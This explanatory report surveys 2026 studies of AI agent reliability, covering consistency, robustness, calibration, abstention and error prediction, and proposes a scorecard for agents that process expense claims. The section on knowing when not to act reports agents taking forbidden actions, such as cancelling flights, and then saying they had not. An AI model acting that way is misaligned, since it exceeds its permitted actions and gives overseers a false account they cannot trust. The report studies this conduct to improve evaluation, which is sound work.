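*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests reliability on questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The November 2026 test has 136 families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on one try. They averaged 86% when they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in total.

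The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on the strict measure. Its errors recurred on the same questions. If they had fallen evenly and independently, its strict score would have been only about 70%. It was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions and right all four times on 97.5%, so asking again would hardly have helped. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

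These figures do not measure the everyday error rate. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On text questions alone, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, but nobody tested how consistently they would answer across all four versions.

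The gap is much larger for business tasks with written policies. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and software access requests, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked the final state of the company's records.

| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
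| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 was nine points ahead of Kimi K3 on average success but 30 points ahead on complete consistency. Qwen3.8 solved 89% of the tasks at least once but could not be relied on to solve them again. Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, another model whose wording changed from run to run.

Agents can also fail consistently on one kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents in a multi-stage analysis correctly go ahead, stop or divert. On the tasks that called for diverting, 11 of 13 agents got no task right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of them. In the expense policy, the closest equivalent to diverting is "refer", and an agent with a similar weakness could score well on a set of claims where the correct decision is mostly "approve".

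### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Repeating a case exactly is only one test of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures across four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way across repeated runs, robustness is whether it still performs well when conditions change, and predictability is whether its confidence matches its results. Safety, which the paper defines narrowly, is how often the agent breaks a constraint and how much harm follows.

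The measure of consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over all cases, where p is a case's success rate. This value is 1 for a case that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The three expense agents would score 0.64, 0.68 and 1.00. The measure deliberately ignores accuracy, so an agent that got every claim wrong would also score 1, and the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

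Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The changes include tool failures, renamed data fields and reworded instructions. Because the ratio compares only totals, it can hide changes to individual labels. If rewording 100 claims makes ten correct labels wrong and ten wrong labels correct, the ratio is 1 even though 20 labels have changed.

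Predictability has two parts that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. An agent that states 90% confidence on every claim and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated. But it has no discrimination, meaning its confidence doesn't separate right labels from wrong ones, so a manager can't use it to choose which claims to review. The Brier score combines both parts by averaging (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the result from 1, so this agent scores 0.91.

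One study ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two tests, one of customer service and the other, GAIA, of general assistants. Overall reliability rose moderately on customer service and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Most models handled tool failures well but were more sensitive to rewording. Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination improved on customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

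The customer-service results cover only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because an earlier check found errors in the other 24. Cao and colleagues report airline counts that match the full set of 50, so faulty tasks may affect their rates. Each test also used a single harness, and a different one could produce a different profile.

### Knowing when not to act

Some cases can't be labeled correctly yet because a fact is missing or two records conflict. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice this, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradictory record. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

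Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, handling 59.5% of pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 was close behind at 59.4%. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. Gemini's rates were 90.5% and 65.4%, while Claude's were 76.5% and 79.0%. If a company used them to pay expense claims, Gemini would make more wrong payments and Claude would ask more unnecessary questions.

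Only some of these failures involve unread evidence. In 74% of failures where the problem came to light during the task, the agent had already seen it in a tool result and carried on anyway. A rate based on unopened records would miss all of those. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the forbidden action and then said it had not. Some agents, for instance, cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A test of expense agents therefore has to check both what the agent wrote and whether it paid the claim.

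Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model, so it is unclear which of these failures would recur. The models they tested, including GPT-5.5, are no longer the newest.

### Predicting errors from the written reasoning

If wrong labels come with recognisable explanations, a company could pick out doubtful cases without running them again. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues tested this on classroom transcripts in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*. Four models sorted teachers' remarks into six categories, such as restating a student's words or pressing for reasoning, and briefly explained each label. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from the words of each explanation whether the label matched the one human experts gave.

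On 6,110 held-out labels, the classifier was right 81% of the time and had an F1 of 0.83. Explanations for wrong labels contained more hedging words, such as "might", and were usually longer. An explanation's words can predict an error even if the explanation doesn't reflect how the model chose its label, and Ahtisham and colleagues do not assume that it does.

The published figures imply that about 46% of the labels were wrong, and that the classifier flagged 76% of the wrong labels and 15% of the correct ones. With a more accurate agent, a larger share of the flags would be false. If the same rates held for 1,000 expense claims with 100 wrong labels, the classifier would flag 207 claims, of which only 76 would be wrong. The flags could still be useful, because only 3% of the other 793 labels would be wrong, compared with 10% of all 1,000. But the rates would probably be different for expense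 claims, because the classifier learned words specific to the classroom categories, such as "verbatim" for restating.

Hedging and length are also unreliable signs of whether any single explanation supports a correct label. In one of the study's examples of hedging, the model writes that a teacher is clarifying the idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". The doubt is about the student's measurement, not the label. For one category, in which a teacher asks students to respond to a classmate's idea, explanations were longer for right labels than for wrong ones. A classifier trained only on that category reached an F1 of 0.46, while the general classifier reached 0.15.

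The signal also varies between models. The classifier's F1 was above 0.85 on GPT-5 and o3, but 0.75 on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Among the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, Anthropic's models hedged in 39%, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A company that treated confident wording as a sign of accuracy would accept nearly all of the OpenAI errors. Kelly and colleagues did not label correct answers, so their figures don't show whether hedging is more common in wrong ones.

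### Shared errors and small samples

Adding a second model judge protects against errors less than it seems to. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 check 19,390 replies by their simulated customer for unsupported claims. The judges agreed on 97% of replies before any discussion, and both had independently raised 89% of the final flags. Yet when two people reviewed 60 of the flagged replies, one confirmed 32 of the flags and the other 30. Both people agreed with the judges on all 60 unflagged replies they reviewed. In a task like this, people could concentrate on the flagged replies and check a smaller sample of the rest.

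Measuring how often rare failures occur requires many cases, no matter who judges them. If an agent makes no harmful errors on 300 independent claims, its true error rate could still be about 1%. In Humanity's First Exam, a perfect result on all 136 families is compatible with a true success rate of 97.3%.

Running the same cases more often doesn't solve this. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the uncertainty of an average into two parts. For M cases with N runs each,

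variance = (τ² + w/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the success chances between cases and w is the average of p(1 − p), the variance between runs of the same case. More runs reduce only the second part.

With 100 claims and five runs per claim, the standard errors of the three expense agents' measured accuracy are 1.3, 1.6 and 3.0 points. Running each agent once on 500 different claims would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points for all three. But a company could not tell the agents apart from a single run per claim, so it needs a large set of claims to measure accuracy and repeated runs on at least part of that set.

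### A scorecard for expense claims

The scorecard below combines measures from these studies and applies them to the expense policy. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Measure | What to count | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right labels, separately for each type of claim | Gold labels |
| Repeatability | Claims right in all five runs, in some and in none | Five runs per claim |
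| Premature decisions | Runs that ended while an unopened fact could change the label | Tool log and a program that applies the four rules |
| Self-correction | Right labels broken, wrong labels fixed | Labels before and after the review |
| False reasoning | Right labels that depend on a false step | Two people reading a random sample of traces |
| Response to changes | Pairs with both labels right | Copies with a new fare, which may change the label, or a new pick-up address, which must not |
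| Restraint | Pairs in which the agent labels the complete claim and asks about the incomplete one before paying anything | Copies without the claimant's status |
| Confidence | Errors among claims confident enough for automatic payment | Confidence stated with each label |

A reasonable start would be 500 claims, with 100 of each of five types: small claims without a receipt, larger claims without a receipt, claims over 500 euros, contractors' claims and ordinary claims. Equal numbers are useful because a random sample would contain few of the rarer types. To estimate overall accuracy, the company then has to weight the results for each type by how often it occurs in practice. Running each claim five times gives 2,500 runs. A program can count everything except the false reasoning and any vague requests in the restraint test.

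The rows should stay separate because an average can hide rare but serious errors, such as a contractor's claim that the agent wrongly approves without a manager seeing it. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for the same reason, and they recommend stricter requirements for agents that act alone. If a manager confirms every label, the company can accept some unstable claims and should worry most about false reasoning, which could persuade the manager to accept a wrong label. If the agent pays claims by itself, wrong approvals matter most, and any type of claim that it repeatedly gets wrong should go to a person.
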